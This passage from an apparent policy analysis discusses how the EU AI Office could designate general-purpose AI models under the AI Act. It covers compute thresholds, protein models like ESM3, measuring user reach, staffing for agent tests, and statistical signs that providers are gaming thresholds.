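The published compute figure most likely belongs to the version with 98 billion parameters. The downloadable version would have had to train on all 771 billion tokens about 15 times to reach even 10^23 FLOP. If so, the downloadable version fails both parts of the Commission's usual test for a general-purpose model. The larger version, which is behind a safety filter, passes the compute part.

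Qureshi and colleagues also treat help with steps in the biorisk chain as a high-impact capability, although the Act defines such capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Point (d) of Annex XIII supports their conclusion better, because it covers the state of the art for each type of input and output, including biological sequences. A leading protein model could therefore count as highly capable for its type.

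On balance, Qureshi and colleagues make a better case for supervising models like ESM3 than for designating them under the present rules. They suggest three other remedies:

- The Commission could revise its guidelines to drop or loosen the language criterion, without involving anyone else.
- The Parliament and the Council could amend Article 51 so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model whether or not it was general-purpose.
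- The EU could add biological models to its list of goods and software under export control, though this would not deal with misuse inside the EU.

The Commission should at least revise the guidelines before it tries to designate a model. If ESM3 were its first case and a court annulled the decision, providers of models like B could cite the ruling as a precedent.

### Counting a model's reach

The number of people who use a model is also a factor in designation. Röttger and colleagues propose measuring this as reach, which they define as the number of people who interact directly with a model. This includes someone who types a question into a chatbot but not someone who reads an AI-written article. Without that limit, the major models would reach almost every internet user.

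Every company that offers a model to many users would report three monthly figures for each model: registered users of its apps and websites, unregistered users (counted by internet address), and customers who connect through a programming interface (API). Only people who made more than a set number of requests would count. The AI Office would then add up the figures from all companies that offer the same model.

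Collecting reports from several companies matters because one API customer can serve millions of people. Suppose a developer has 2 million users of its own chatbot and 5,000 API customers, one of which runs an app with 3 million users. The developer's report would show about 2 million users, and adding the app company's report would bring the total to about 5 million. This total would count some people twice, but Röttger and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible. They reject downloads, online mentions and surveys as substitutes, partly because many people do not know which model they are using.

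The proposal and an agent test address different dangers. Röttger and colleagues are mainly concerned with biases that slightly influence each user and add up across a population, such as a political slant or a gender stereotype. Even a model far from the frontier can have this effect. They consider such harms less severe than those from frontier capabilities, but almost certainly already present. It is doubtful whether these harms meet the Act's requirement that a systemic risk be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of advanced models.

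The count has serious gaps for agents. It leaves out people who run a model privately on their own computers, which is how an attacker might use B. It also counts a person who runs 1,000 agents as one user and leaves out the companies those agents attack. The AI Office could ask for the number of agent sessions and the total hours they ran, which hosting companies could probably report just as easily.

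Reach therefore belongs in the fourth step, as evidence about impact. It would be a poor filter in an earlier step. The Act's presumption applies once a provider has made a model available to 10,000 business users, whether or not they use it, so any model on a large cloud platform could meet it. Röttger and colleagues have a much higher number in mind, probably in the millions.

### Priorities and staff

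The Commission de-prioritised the designation criteria in February 2026, when its priorities for the year included procedural rules for general-purpose models, as Bertuzzi reported from an internal document. It has since adopted procedural rules in the implementing act. That could free some time for the criteria, but there is no sign yet that the Commission has taken them up. It can still designate models in the meantime, because Annex XIII already applies.

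Staffing is the other constraint. Stan put the evaluation unit at 36 people in July 2026. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the AI Office employed more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, which may be the unit Stan describes. Forkast, a news site, reports that new recruitment will bring the office's total to about 165. That is still small by the estimate of the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

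The number of agent tests determines whether there are enough staff to run the sequence. Suppose each test, including preparation and checking, takes three people four weeks, or 12 person-weeks. If the screen selects ten models a year for testing, the tests take 120 person-weeks, roughly the annual work of three people. Testing 100 models a year would occupy about 27 people, three quarters of a unit of 36. The same staff also have to supervise the providers already in the class and investigate incidents like those of 2026.

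Outside help could raise the limit. The implementing act allows the Commission to keep a standing list of independent experts and appoint evaluators from it without running a new selection each time. The scientific panel, whose tasks include advising on classification and evaluation methods, had first met only shortly before enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It could start with the screen and the choice of reference model, because the later steps depend on both.

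### Signs that a test is failing

When legal duties depend on a number, companies have a reason to influence it. A measure becomes less reliable when people treat it as a target, a problem economists call Goodhart's law. Participants in the survey by Schuett and colleagues generally agreed that AI companies might underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. Some also thought developers could game compute thresholds.

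The easiest sign of the rule's influence to detect is an unusually large number of models just under a threshold. The Commission could compare two ranges of equal proportional width, from 8 × 10^24 to 10^25 operations and from 10^25 to 1.25 × 10^25. If the rule had no influence, each range should contain roughly the same number of models. Under that assumption, the chance that two or fewer of 14 models would fall above the threshold is less than 1 percent. A single model close to the threshold, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro with its estimated 9.4 × 10^24 operations of pre-training, is not evidence of influence.

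Models can cluster just below the compute threshold without any dishonesty. A company may lawfully train a slightly smaller model to avoid the cost of the extra duties. It may also choose whichever accepted method of estimating compute gives the lower figure. In either case, the threshold would separate models that hardly differ, so the Commission should examine those just below it more closely.

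Other signs would show up in the results of the later steps:

- Nearly every model passes the screen, or nearly every model fails it. The questions are then too easy or too hard to save any work.
- Providers advertise much higher agent scores than they submit, or the AI Office gets much higher scores than they do.
- More developers distil their models from much larger ones, so that less of the compute behind them counts.
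- Providers regularly win reassessment after six months, which would suggest that the Commission designates models too late or ties its bar too closely to the newest ones.
- Serious incidents involve models that the screen had rejected.

Incidents reveal the screen's mistakes only after harm has occurred. The AI Office could find them earlier by giving the full agent test to a random sample of the models that failed the screen. Suppose that 60 models fail in a year and the Office tests ten of them. If one turns out to be a strong agent, the best estimate is that the screen missed about six in total. If none does, the result is only mildly reassuring, because even if the screen had missed 12 of the 60, a sample of ten would include none of them about one time in ten.
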